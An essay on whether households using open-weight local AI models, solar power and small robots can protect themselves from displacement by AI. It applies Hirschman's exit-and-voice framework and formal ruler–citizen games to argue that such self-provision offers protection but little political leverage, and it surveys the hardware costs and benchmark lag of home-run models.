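# Self-provision and exit with open AI models: protection without political leverage

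## The hope of living independently with open AI models

Self-provision means producing goods and services for one's own household or community instead of buying them or receiving them from the state. People have long done this with gardens, wells and workshops. Now that anyone can download a capable AI model, some writers propose a more ambitious version, in which a household or village has solar panels, small robots, workshop tools and an AI model running on its own computer. It would use these to provide its own food, power and advice without an employer or a welfare office. Most of these writers expect AI to take over a large share of paid work, and they want a living that does not depend on wages.

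### What the advocates propose

Gregg Barber's *The Productive Sovereign* (2026) is one of the most compact recent statements of this hope. It starts from the economist John Bates Clark's theory that a competitive market pays labor what the last worker hired adds to output. Barber reasons that if AI does the same task at almost no cost, that addition approaches zero, and so does the wage. (More precisely, an employer will not pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job, so the wage falls to that price, which may be very low.) The usual remedies are to tax AI capital and pay everyone a basic income, or to build AI that assists workers. Barber objects that both keep people inside the system that is displacing them.

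Barber would have them own five things instead. The first is energy, from solar panels and batteries that an AI system manages. The second is food, grown on a small acreage with sensors, greenhouses and field robots. The third is tools and spare parts, made with AI-aided design and 3D printing. The fourth, which Barber calls the keystone, is a locally hosted AI model that serves as agronomist, engineer, physician and legal adviser: "No subscription. No surveillance. No killswitch." The fifth is commerce, in which the household still buys and sells, but only where it chooses to. Barber argues that the household's wage then becomes irrelevant because its cost of living collapses.

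The essay gives no budget, acreage or yields. Barber concedes that the arrangement takes substantial capital today, but he expects it to take very little in a decade, when he also expects the full job losses to have arrived. This timing is a problem for people without savings, who would have to buy the panels and robots at today's prices while they still have wages.

*An intentional community for the next decade*, the web page of a group that is recruiting members, proposes a village version. It offers "a blueprint for autarky, supported by careful technology" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency). A handful of households within walking distance would share systems for water, energy, food and care, with AI tools maintaining them in the background, and no single supplier or platform could bring daily life to a halt. The workshop part of the hope is older. In *Designing Reality*, a 2017 book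 about machines that make objects from digital designs, Gershenfeld, Gershenfeld and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue that families and neighborhoods could come to "literally own the means of production" if the machines keep improving at their present exponential rate.

The hope of living independently through self-provision is older than AI. In *The Homebrew Industrial Revolution* (2010), the anarchist writer Kevin Carson draws on a long decentralist tradition that includes the worker co-operatives of the 1830s, Ebenezer Howard's garden cities, Gandhi's spinning wheel, and the American Ralph Borsodi, who warned in 1933 against depending on others for the necessities of life. Carson argues that these experiments stayed small because of factory machinery. Craftsmen with hand tools had been able to walk out and set up for themselves, as twenty striking tailors did in New York in 1768, but machinery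 ended that. When the Knights of Labor, an American workers' organization, founded co-operatives in the 1880s, they had little capital and outdated machines, and the network collapsed under economic warfare from organized business. Carson thinks cheap computer-controlled tools reverse the change, since a home-built set might cost two months of a semi-skilled worker's wages.

For Carson, the household gains security, because the ability to meet one's needs with one's own labor, land and tools "can't be taken away by a recession or a corporate decision" to move production abroad. He imagines a vegetable farmer who trades produce for clothes with a seamstress nearby. Neither can live wholly off the other, but each keeps a supplier and a customer when the wider economy slumps. He also admits that in a total collapse, with no factories making microchips, the computer-controlled tools would eventually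 fail. All of this concerns security against markets, not against a state that might take some of the household's produce as tax.

### Open-weight models and local models

An AI language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Training sets the numbers. Most people use a company's service, which sends their prompts to a model running in a data center. The company keeps the file, whereas the developer of an open-weight model publishes it, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy. A copy that runs on the user's own computer is called a local model.

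The difference is mostly control. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) points out that companies often retire model versions that people have come to rely on, and that they generally hide the model's reasoning and how it carries information between sessions. A company cannot retire a copy stored on someone else's disk. Price has become a second motive. According to *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, the people who ran models at home or in the office were for years mainly those with confidential data, until a rapid change in cloud prices in 2026 led other developers to do the same.

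Poorer users, though, will often need to run open-weight models on someone else's hardware. *Accelerationist manifesto for surviving becoming part of the permanent underclass*, whose author lives on odd technical contracts and shifts packing meat in a supermarket, recommends paying a small firm to host them. Such models "cannot just disappear overnight", and if one host closes or raises its prices, another can offer the same file. The manifesto advises against buying the hardware because, even before a shortage drove prices up, the smallest adequate machine cost about $2,000, or a hundred months of a $20 subscription. People who follow this advice still need some company to host the model, though not any particular one.

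Software can also look local when it is not. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), a retrospective by Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes most personal-AI systems as a thin layer of coordination on the user's machine, while "the intelligence is leased from someone else's data center". Barber's line about the killswitch holds only if the model itself runs at home, and even then only for the copy already on the disk. Training a new model is expensive, and Raffel worries that the rich companies that now give their models away will stop as costs rise.

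### Why rulers might stop needing people

Living independently with open AI models would be a hobby if wages and public services looked secure. A more political reason to want it comes from an argument about why governments treat their citizens tolerably. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their favor. The explicit way is through voting and choosing what to buy. The implicit way, which they suspect may matter more, is through the institutions' inability to run without people. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need pushed them toward public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who come from the population and can refuse an order.

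AI could end the need for people without any sudden seizure of power. Each company or ministry would replace people because its rivals were doing so. Tax revenue would come increasingly from AI profits, and automated surveillance and weapons would do work that human officers might have refused. Kulveit and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from people living comfortably but without influence to people struggling to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The severe outcome should especially concern people who provide for themselves, since a household that grows its own food still has to keep its land.

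The best-known version of the argument comes from Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Powerful actors, meaning states, companies and bureaucracies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats.
2. Where a state's income comes from many kinds of human work, it earns more by making its people more productive. It therefore builds schools, roads and reliable courts, and people with skills and incomes gain the power to bargain.
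3. AI that works more cheaply than people cuts this link. Companies first stop hiring juniors, then lay off staff from the bottom of the hierarchy upward.
4. States come to live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. The authors expect that share to grow and income taxes to matter less.
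5. Money spent on people's education or welfare no longer brings a return, and people without wages have little to bargain with. They live on charity or go without.

The name echoes the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their ordinary citizens worse than countries with varied economies do. Political scientists call a state that lives on income from such resources a rentier state. Saudi Arabia's government gets about three quarters of its revenue from oil, and a government in that position can neglect its people's productivity without going broke.

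But the record is mixed, and Drago and Laine themselves report cases that don't fit neatly. Norway draws about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is among the best places in the world to live, but it had a stable democracy and a competent, fairly honest civil service before it found oil. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is harder to explain this way. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the two countries. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog trace the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt.

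So oil money does not by itself make a ruler neglectful. It removes the first of the two reasons in step 1, and what happens next depends on the second, whether people can still endanger the ruler's position. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the second reason too. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some motive to develop their people, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks; neither need apply to a state run on AI. Better surveillance and cheap armed drones might also make revolt hopeless. Much of the pessimism about autocracies depends on this last step, which is a forecast that no oil state can test. If it is wrong, people whom the economy no longer needs might still get roughly what Omanis got.

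### Spreading AI to keep people useful

Drago and Laine's remedy has three parts. They would build defenses against AI-aided pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue systems, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralize control of AI. They would also strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI as widely as possible. Their proposals for spreading it are much like Barber's: open-weight models, robots that small owners can train for their own tasks, and eventually "a GPU in every home" (a GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models). They worry about a period in which an AI worker costs about $20,000 a year, which a company replacing an employee could afford but most individuals could not. Open models would help lower that price.

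Drago and Laine's purpose, however, is close to the opposite of Barber's. They want people to go on supplying what "powerful states and companies need", so that the powerful keep a selfish reason to invest in them. In the longer term, they picture each person having an AI agent that earns money in the wider economy, with the state taxing that person's income. Raffel doubts that a local model alone would stop a company from replacing a worker. He makes a related proposal to train models so closely on one person's judgment and style that an employer could use the model only by working with that person.

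A household that withdraws uses the same equipment to grow and make things for itself. It earns little that anyone can tax and buys little from which a company can profit. By Drago and Laine's own reasoning, it gives up the first reason the powerful have for looking after it, and does so before AI has taken that reason away. The self-provider can fairly reply that Drago and Laine concede that keeping people useful will not work forever, since AI will eventually outdo them at more and more tasks. If people will stop being useful anyway, it seems prudent to start providing for oneself now. I think both sides have a point, because they want different things.

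### Protection and leverage

The usual terms for this choice, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit is withdrawing from a firm, organization or state, whether by moving away or by ceasing to use or supply it. Voice is trying to change what it does, by complaint, voting, protest or negotiation. The Productive Sovereign is a plan for exit. Carson, who is sympathetic to exit, allows in *Exit and Voice* that avoiding a bad policy is often easier than changing it, but argues that people who have exit and no voice are free only to choose whose subjects they will be. The same problem arises in the village, where people who share a power grid or a house still need one set of rules, and somebody has to decide them.

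Exit can also give the person who leaves protection, leverage or both. Protection is how well off a person remains after a ruler has acted against them, and leverage is the ability to change what a ruler chooses to do. Suppose a government halves unemployment benefit. A jobless family in a rented flat falls behind with the rent. Another jobless family lives on a smallholding with no mortgage, where it has solar panels, grows vegetables and uses a local model to help repair the pump. It gives up a few comforts but still has enough to eat. This second family has protection but no leverage. The benefit is still half what it was, and if the family never claims again, the government saves a little more.

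If the two adults on the smallholding were the only doctors in a district whose workers and taxes the government needs, they could threaten to close the practice and live off the land until the government restored the benefit. Officials would have reason to believe them, because the garden would keep them fed, but the threat would have force only because the government needs doctors. Once an AI system could run the practice just as well, they would lose that leverage, even though they could still feed themselves.

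## When the threat to leave changes what a ruler does

The two doctors could put pressure on their government because it needed their work and they could live without its money. Political scientists arrived at these two conditions through the work of Hirschman (1970), who asked in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* how customers, members and citizens react when an organization they rely on gets worse, and when their reaction makes it improve.

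### Hirschman and the Nigerian railway

Exit works through money. When a bakery's bread gets worse, some customers go elsewhere, takings fall, and the baker has a reason to look for the fault. Nobody has to argue with the baker or persuade the other customers. But the baker can't tell from falling takings whether the problem is the flour or the oven. A customer who complains can explain what is wrong, although complaining takes time and some courage, and the baker may not listen. In a 1974 follow-up paper, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (reprinted 1980) contrasted the detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Exit can even fail to alert the baker that something is wrong. If three bakeries are equally bad and customers keep moving among them, each baker gains as many customers as he loses and notices nothing.

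Either leaving or complaining may lead to a repair. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of customers, some who leave quickly and alert it to the problem and others who stay and give it time to recover. But the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained loudest, because they care most about quality and so notice a decline early and mind it more. Easy exit can therefore weaken voice, since the customers who remain are those who mind less or cannot leave.

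Hirschman had seen this happen on the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. The trains carried peanuts from the north to the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt, some 800 miles away. A railway should easily beat trucks at hauling such a bulky load that far, yet shippers were moving to trucks because the rail service was so bad. The railway had not improved, although an economist would expect this competition to force it to, and Hirschman wanted to know why.

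Part of the answer was that the railway belonged to the state, and its managers were fairly confident that the national treasury would cover their losses. They lost revenue when shippers left, but they didn't face bankruptcy. The other part was that the shippers whom bad service hurt most were the first to hire trucks, and once they were moving their peanuts by road, they had little reason to keep fighting the railway. The wider public didn't press for reform either, which would have required a politically difficult overhaul of the management, because people could tolerate bad trains as long as there were trucks. Hirschman suspected that the railway would have done better as a monopoly, because its angriest customers would have had no alternative and would have put intense pressure on its managers.

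This is one economist's interpretation of one railway, with no similar line free of truck competition for comparison. It therefore explains how exit can fail, but not how often. The failure also required both causes. If the treasury had refused to pay, the managers would have had to win the shippers back or close down, even without complaints.

Hirschman saw the same pattern in public schools when the parents who cared most about teaching moved their children to private ones. Schoppa (2022) notes in *Taking Voice Seriously*, a review of how political scientists have used the book, that officials might even welcome the quieter life that followed. Hirschman also compared the railway with a social group that loses its most valuable members.

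A village with its own well and solar panels is in much the same position as the shippers with trucks. If the water company neglects the district's pipes, the villagers who might have led a campaign to fix them no longer use them. And a state that lives on taxes from AI companies, as Drago and Laine expect, would be cushioned much as the Nigerian treasury cushioned the railway.

### People who stay and say nothing

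Hirschman's dissatisfied customer either leaves or speaks up. The political theorist Brian Barry (1974) criticized the internal logic of Hirschman's book in a *Review Article*. As Schoppa recounts, Barry saw whether to leave and whether to speak as two separate decisions. A person can therefore complain and leave, leave quietly, stay and complain, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman did not properly account for the last of these, which is very common.

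Barry also disliked how Hirschman used loyalty, which for Hirschman meant an attachment that keeps people in an organization and moves them to improve it. Barry called it an "ad hoc equation-filler" because it could explain almost any outcome after the event. A loyal member might just as well "suffer in silence" as try to improve the organization.

A ruler can't tell from silence alone why people make no demands. A family that can feed itself may stop claiming benefits, voting and writing to officials. Its neighbors, who have no land and depend on every payment, may be just as quiet because they expect complaints to achieve nothing.

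### The game between a ruler and a citizen

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) adds staying silently as a possible response and turns Hirschman's argument into a game. The game specifies who moves when, what each player can do and what each gets at the end. It begins with a ruler who harms the citizen on purpose and gains from it, whereas Hirschman imagined decline as an accident that managers would want to fix if they knew about it.

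The citizen, who may represent a whole group, starts with a benefit worth 1, such as money, property or a civil right. The extended version of the game then runs as follows.

1. The ruler either leaves the benefit alone or seizes it.
2. If the ruler seizes it, the citizen exits, protests or submits. Protest costs the citizen *c* and costs the ruler *g*.
3. If the citizen protests, the ruler either gives the benefit back or ignores the protest.
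4. If the ruler ignores it, the citizen either exits or submits.

Clark and colleagues call submission "loyalty", although citizens in this game submit because they are "simply powerless to do otherwise". The exit payoff, E, is what a citizen has after withdrawing, with submission valued at zero. The loyalty value, L, is what the ruler gains from a citizen who stays and cooperates, for example by working, paying taxes or lending support. L, *c* and *g* are all above zero, and E is below 1 because a citizen with a better outside option would have left before anybody seized anything. These are the possible outcomes and their payoffs.

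| What happens | Ruler gets | Citizen gets |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler does not seize | L | 1 |
| The ruler seizes, the citizen exits | 1 | E |
| The ruler seizes, the citizen submits | 1 + L | 0 |
| The citizen protests, the ruler gives the benefit back | L − *g* | 1 − *c* |
| The citizen protests, the ruler ignores it, the citizen exits | 1 − *g* | E − *c* |
| The citizen protests, the ruler ignores it, the citizen submits | 1 + L − *g* | −*c* |

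Both players know all these numbers, so each can predict what the other will do by working backward from the last move. After a failed protest, the citizen has lost the same amount by protesting whether they leave or submit, so leaving is better if E is above zero. Clark and colleagues say that such a citizen has a credible exit threat.

One step earlier, the ruler decides how to answer the protest. If the citizen will submit, the ruler ignores the protest and keeps both the benefit and the citizen's cooperation. If the citizen will leave, the ruler must choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the citizen's cooperation, worth L, and gives way only if L is above 1. The cost *g* makes no difference here, because the ruler bears it either way.

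The citizen can foresee whether the ruler would ignore a protest. If so, protesting is a waste of effort, and the citizen leaves if E is above zero and otherwise submits. If protest would succeed, it is worth 1 − *c*, and the citizen protests unless leaving is worth more. So the opening move has four possible results.

- If E is zero or less, the ruler seizes the benefit and the citizen submits, whatever the value of L.
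- If E is above zero and L is 1 or less, the ruler seizes the benefit and the citizen leaves.
- If E is above zero but no more than 1 − *c*, and L is above 1, the ruler does not seize, because a protest would force it to give the benefit back.
- If E is above 1 − *c* and L is above 1, the ruler does not seize, because the citizen would leave at once without protesting.

The ruler therefore holds back only if L is above 1 and E is above 0. A ruler with L above 1 is dependent, meaning it values the citizen's cooperation more than what it could take from the citizen. Any other ruler is autonomous. The same government can be dependent on some people and autonomous toward others. Clark and colleagues give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, whose governments looked after the industries that relied on advanced technology and highly skilled people, and preyed on the general population.

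A family that pays little tax but owns a field where somebody wants to build a data center has an L far below 1, because the family contributes little compared with what the field would bring. This is true even if officials are quite pleased to have them in the district.

### Three households

Some invented numbers show how much depends on L. Suppose that protest costs a household 0.3 in every case.

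| Household | L | E | Ruler's choice | Household's response | Ruler gets | Household gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for its work, with a small plot | 1.5 | 0.2 | Does not seize | Stays | 1.5 | 1 |
| Not needed, with nothing to fall back on | 0.4 | −0.2 | Seizes | Submits | 1.4 | 0 |
| Not needed, well equipped to live apart | 0.4 | 0.6 | Seizes | Leaves | 1 | 0.6 |

The household with the small plot is safe, although it would live rather poorly on it. If the ruler seized the benefit, the household would protest, since a successful protest is worth 0.7 to it and leaving only 0.2. The ruler would then give in, because keeping the household is worth 1.5 to the ruler and keeping the benefit only 1. The ruler would therefore gain nothing from the seizure and lose from the protest.

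The household that nobody needs and that has nowhere to go loses the benefit. If it gets solar panels, a greenhouse and a local model, the value of leaving, E, rises from −0.2 to 0.6. The ruler still seizes the benefit, but the household now leaves and keeps 0.6 instead of ending up with nothing. Protesting first would leave it with only 0.3, because the ruler would ignore the protest and the household would leave anyway. Better exit therefore protects the household but gives it no leverage, since the ruler seizes the benefit in both cases.

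When the household leaves, the ruler ends up with 1 instead of the 1.4 it would have had if the household had submitted. But the ruler could have kept the household's cooperation only by leaving the benefit alone, which would have given it 0.4. Withdrawal can therefore hurt a ruler without changing its decision.

Much less equipment would protect a household that the ruler needs. With L at 1.5 and E at −0.2, the ruler seizes the benefit, the household submits, and the ruler collects 2.5. If E rises to only 0.2, the ruler stops seizing the benefit, and the household's payoff rises from 0 to 1 without it having to move out or give up its job.

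Cheap AI may well change both numbers. Local models and small robots would raise E, while automation of paid work would lower L. If E rises first, the ruler has to leave the household alone until L drops to 1 or below, however good the household's equipment is by then. If L falls first, the household never gets this period of protection.

### Exit as a threat and exit as a fact

Hirschman had more faith in departure itself. He wrote that losing revenue was supposed to concentrate managers' minds. Clark and colleagues point out that this assumes the managers depend on the customers who are leaving. They also reverse his view of how exit and voice are related. Hirschman thought people often decide whether to leave by first considering whether voice might work, whereas in the game voice works only because the person using it could leave.

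That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because Clark and colleagues define exit very broadly. Exit includes emigrating, moving savings, working less, sending a child to a private school and voting for another party. A citizen with no land or tools may therefore still have a credible threat to vote for another party at the next election. Self-provision is one of several ways to get E above zero, and a government that can lose office may depend on people who produce nothing it could tax.

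Nobody has to carry out an effective threat to leave. When the ruler depends on a citizen who could leave, it never seizes the benefit, and an observer sees neither protest nor departure. This makes the citizen's influence hard to measure. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose holdings reportedly came to 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto was "To be, not to be seen". A lack of protest also doesn't show that a ruler has little need for its people, since even a dependent ruler can ignore citizens who have nowhere to go. Clark and colleagues warn against assuming that the rulers of China or North Korea do not need their people, and they point to East Germany, whose rulers looked secure until 1989.

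Once a household has left, however, it has nothing more to withhold. The ruler has already lost L and has no further reason to bargain, except to get the household back. This is a problem for the more thorough versions of the self-provision plan, in which the household gives up its trade and its tax number. A household that could manage without them can threaten to leave only while it still has them.

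#### When the ruler is unsure

The game so far assumes that the ruler knows exactly how well a citizen could live outside. If the ruler does not know this, people with no real alternative can sometimes gain by protesting alongside people who have one. Suppose a dependent ruler cannot tell which kind of household is protesting and believes with probability *p* that it would leave if ignored. Giving way keeps the household's cooperation, worth L, but loses the benefit, worth 1. Ignoring the protest keeps the benefit and, with probability 1 − *p*, the cooperation as well. The ruler does at least as well by giving way if *p* is at least 1/L, which is two-thirds when L is 1.5.

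So a village that looks able to feed itself might be left in peace even if its greenhouse is mostly for show. Clark and colleagues advise citizens without a credible exit threat to avoid revealing that they lack one. But the bluff would not work against an autonomous ruler, because when L is at or below 1, the ruler does not prefer to give way even when certain that the household would leave.

When a citizen does not know whether the ruler depends on them, both sides tend to be worse off. The citizen may protest and get nothing, or may leave without complaining when a complaint would have worked.

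#### What a promise is worth

In a further version of the game, Clark and colleagues replace the single benefit with a yearly tax. For example, a household with an income of 100 whose tax rises from 20 to 50 keeps 50 a year if it carries on as before. Its threat to exit is credible only if the next best use of its time and property would bring it more than 50 a year, after any tax on that use. A vegetable garden that saves it 10 a year would not make the threat credible.

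The ruler can collect 50 this year and nothing afterwards, if the household withdraws, or it can keep the lower rate and collect 20 every year. It will prefer the lower rate if it values next year's money at 60 per cent or more of this year's, and otherwise it will take the 50.

Clark and colleagues use this version to explain why some rulers accepted parliaments. A ruler who needs people today may promise to treat them well, but if they expect the ruler to need them less later, they have reason to doubt the promise and may withdraw their investments now. The ruler can reassure them by accepting institutions that will limit what the ruler can do in future. Applied to AI, this suggests that people who still have leverage would do better to use it to secure rules and courts that will last after that leverage is gone than to get one more year of low taxes.

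In the game's terms, the resource curse sets in when oil makes a government autonomous. Clark and colleagues therefore expect the share of the government's income that comes from oil to matter, not the size of the deposits. They also expect oil to do more to prevent democracy from emerging than to destroy an existing one, and they list Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States alongside Norway as countries where democracy came before oil. If income from AI works like income from oil, citizens of established democracies would start from a better position than people who are still asking for a vote.

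### Whether people organize at all

Clark and colleagues treat citizens as one player. They explicitly set aside the collective action problem, in which each person gains from a successful protest whether or not they took part and so has a reason to stay at home. Their game leaves out what went wrong on the Nigerian railway, because a single player cannot lose its most vocal members.

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) models a ruler and citizens dividing something worth 1. Citizens can organize, at some loss to themselves, and then bargain over the division, or they can stay unorganized and take whatever the ruler offers. Unorganized citizens get exactly what they would have by leaving, since the ruler has to offer that much and no more. Organized citizens get (1 + their exit payoff − the ruler's exit payoff) / 2, where the ruler's exit payoff is what the ruler would have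 if the citizens left.

Suppose, for illustration, that organizing reduces the people's payoff by 0.25 and that the ruler gets 0.2 if they leave. When leaving is worth 0.2 to the people, organizing gets them a share of 0.5. That leaves them with 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 they would get without organizing, so they organize. If better tools for living apart raise the value of leaving to 0.4, organizing would get them a share of 0.6 and leave them with 0.35. They can get 0.4 without organizing, so they don't organize. They are better off than before, but their share of what the ruler divides has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

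This reconciles two views that seemed to conflict. Exit strengthens people who have already organized, because they can bargain for more, but it gives people who haven't organized less reason to do so. Gehlbach also finds that people are less likely to organize when their leaving would do the ruler little harm. Suppose the ruler's payoff without them rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as it might if machines took over most of the work, while organizing still costs 0.25 and leaving is worth 0.2 to the people. Organizing would then get them only 0.35, or 0.1 after the cost, so they would do better to stay silent and accept 0.2.

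Gehlbach's ruler can also give up part of what it holds, whereas the ruler in Clark and colleagues' game takes everything or nothing. If the household's L is again 0.4 and its exit payoff is 0.2, a ruler that leaves it 0.2 of the benefit gets the remaining 0.8 plus cooperation worth 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Taking everything would yield only 1, because the household would leave. So people may have a little leverage even over an autonomous ruler, which could do without them. But if the household's exit payoff were 0.6, the ruler would have to leave it 0.6 to keep it and would end up with only 0.8, so it would take everything and let the household go. In this variant, people have leverage only while their cooperation is worth more to the ruler than their independence is worth to them. A fall in L or a rise in E makes that condition harder to meet.

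Schoppa goes further and argues that people can gain influence from having no way out. If a dictator multiplied the price of water by five, people could not stop drinking it or buy it more cheaply elsewhere. Even those who would never otherwise have joined a protest would have a strong reason to join this one, and more would follow as they saw the crowd growing. A cautious dictator would double the price first and watch how people react. Voice can then change policy before anyone threatens the government, because the ruler learns from it how far they can go. Schoppa concludes that rulers respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in between.

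If Schoppa is right, half-finished self-provision could leave people in an unfortunate position. A rainwater tank and a few solar panels might soften a price rise enough that their owners do not protest, but not enable them to live independently, so the ruler does not fear losing them. That is plausible, but Schoppa's curves illustrate an argument rather than plot data, and the article calls for experiments to test it. The evidence for the wider framework is not strong either. Gehlbach cites a review of thirty years of work on exit and voice that found the empirical support disappointing, and John and Dowding (2016), in *Spanning Exit and Voice*, judge the framework's impact on political science modest so far.

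Schoppa's reply to the exit theorists also depends on the ruler having something to lose. The dictator watches the crowd because a large enough crowd might overthrow the government. Other rulers hold back because they want a healthy economy to tax next year. A ruler with an automated police force and an income from data centers would learn from a protest that people were thirsty, but might do nothing about it.

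Citizens can also gain leverage if protest is no longer a cost to them. In his follow-up paper, Hirschman wrote that the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 had changed his mind about this. People can want to march for a cause for its own sake, as "the next best thing" to getting the policy. In Clark and colleagues' game, *c* would then be negative, and citizens would protest even when they expected the ruler to ignore them and had nowhere to go. The ruler would have to weigh the cost of that protest, *g*, against the benefit of seizing, and would not seize if *g* were above 1, even though E was below zero. The credible threats of revolt that Eibl and Hertog found behind the generosity of Oman's ruler seem closer to this than to anything a household could achieve by growing its own food.

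### An exit payoff that nobody can take

Clark and colleagues also treat E as a fixed number. The ruler can seize the benefit but cannot affect E, what the citizen lives on after leaving. This assumption fits a banker who moves money abroad fairly well, but it fits a smallholder badly, because the field, the well and the panels stay where the ruler can seize them.

In Gehlbach's model, rulers can interfere with exit. They nearly always gain from making it harder to organize, but making it harder to leave has mixed effects. It lets them offer people less, but people who cannot leave are more likely to organize. A ruler afraid of a united opposition may therefore prefer that a few families leave and live by themselves.

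A ruler with no such fear could follow people who leave and take what they hold. The household that left with 0.6 in the example kept all of it only because the game gives the ruler no further move. If the ruler could afterwards take 0.7, in produce or in land, leaving would be worth −0.1. The household would expect this and submit at the start, even though it still had all its equipment.

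## What a household can run and make with local models

The exit payoff in Clark and colleagues' game can be any number below 1, but a real household's payoff depends on its equipment. A model that runs at home has to give useful help, and that help has to replace things the household now pays for. Home computers have come much closer to providing useful help than to replacing those purchases.

### Memory, speed and power

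A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer reads parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. So a home machine is limited by how much memory it has, how fast it can read that memory, and how much electricity it draws.

A machine's memory mostly determines which models it can run. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese developer Qwen released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 54 gigabytes (GB). Home users usually quantize the model, which means rounding each parameter to 4 bits (half a byte). The parameters then take up 13.5 GB, but the model is slightly worse. The computer also needs memory for the conversation and the program itself, and ApX's hardware guide, *Qwen 3.8 27B*, puts the total at about 17 GB for a fairly short conversation. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX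 5090, has 32 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version.

A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at the same compression, or sixteen of those cards. The largest open-weight models are even bigger. *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is about 1,560 GB, or 49 cards, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Enthusiasts can fit a trillion-parameter model into a few hundred gigabytes of ordinary computer memory by compressing it further, but it then runs slowly.

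Memory speed limits how fast a laptop can run a large model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro. The laptop has to read about 40 GB for every token, and its memory delivers 546 GB a second, so it can't produce more than about 14 tokens a second. In practice it produces 8 to 12. Some newer models run faster because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time, and runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may need a different part of it.

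Power use matters most to a household that generates its own electricity. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, by the software founder Ellis, describes a professional graphics card that draws 600 watts when busy and 15 when idle. An hour at full load uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which a few solar panels can easily supply. Running the card at full load around the clock would use 14.4 kilowatt-hours a day, about half the electricity an average American home uses.

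The hardware has become much more expensive. An RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in early 2025 and at least $5,000 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in November that graphics card prices overall had risen 35 percent in three months. A used data-center card is a cheaper option. TWiT.tv's *Affordable AI* (2026) features a hobbyist who runs 27-billion-parameter models on one with 32 GB of memory, which sells for about $700 but needs a special enclosure and an added fan.

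### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how far models small enough to run at home on a single RTX 5090 lagged behind the best models anywhere. The small models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later on four measures: a science exam, a general knowledge exam, a composite index and a ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI added that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

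Between January and May 2026, the average lag for open-weight models of any size, including those too large to run at home, was four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, the lag on cybersecurity tasks was six to seven months.

Together, two later figures give a rough update on how far home-size models trail proprietary ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open model to the first proprietary model that reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. In June 2026 the large open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. In August the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one graphics card, scored 52, according to the investor Tunguz in *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*. It therefore passed GPT-5.4's level about five months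 after GPT-5.4 came out in early March.

That is a short lag, but the frontier had moved on by then, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 in June. The index also overstates the performance of compressed home copies, because it tests full-precision models on servers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers scores by 1 to 3 points. Qwen3.8-27B also reasons at great length by default. In *Bench maxed*, a complaint on the model's download page, a user argues that this raises its scores but takes extra time and tokens that the developer doesn't show. Another user replies that the model is simply better. Both may be right, but the long reasoning means a long wait on a slow home machine.

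Qwen's own results suggest that a small model is weakest on expert knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier frontier model, at operating a computer through its screen (84.3 against 72.7), but lower on a broad exam of expert knowledge (30.8 against 40.0). Tunguz's explanation is that a small model has memorized less and must work more out by reasoning. This is a difficulty for Barber's plan to use the local model as physician, agronomist and lawyer, since all three need to know many facts.

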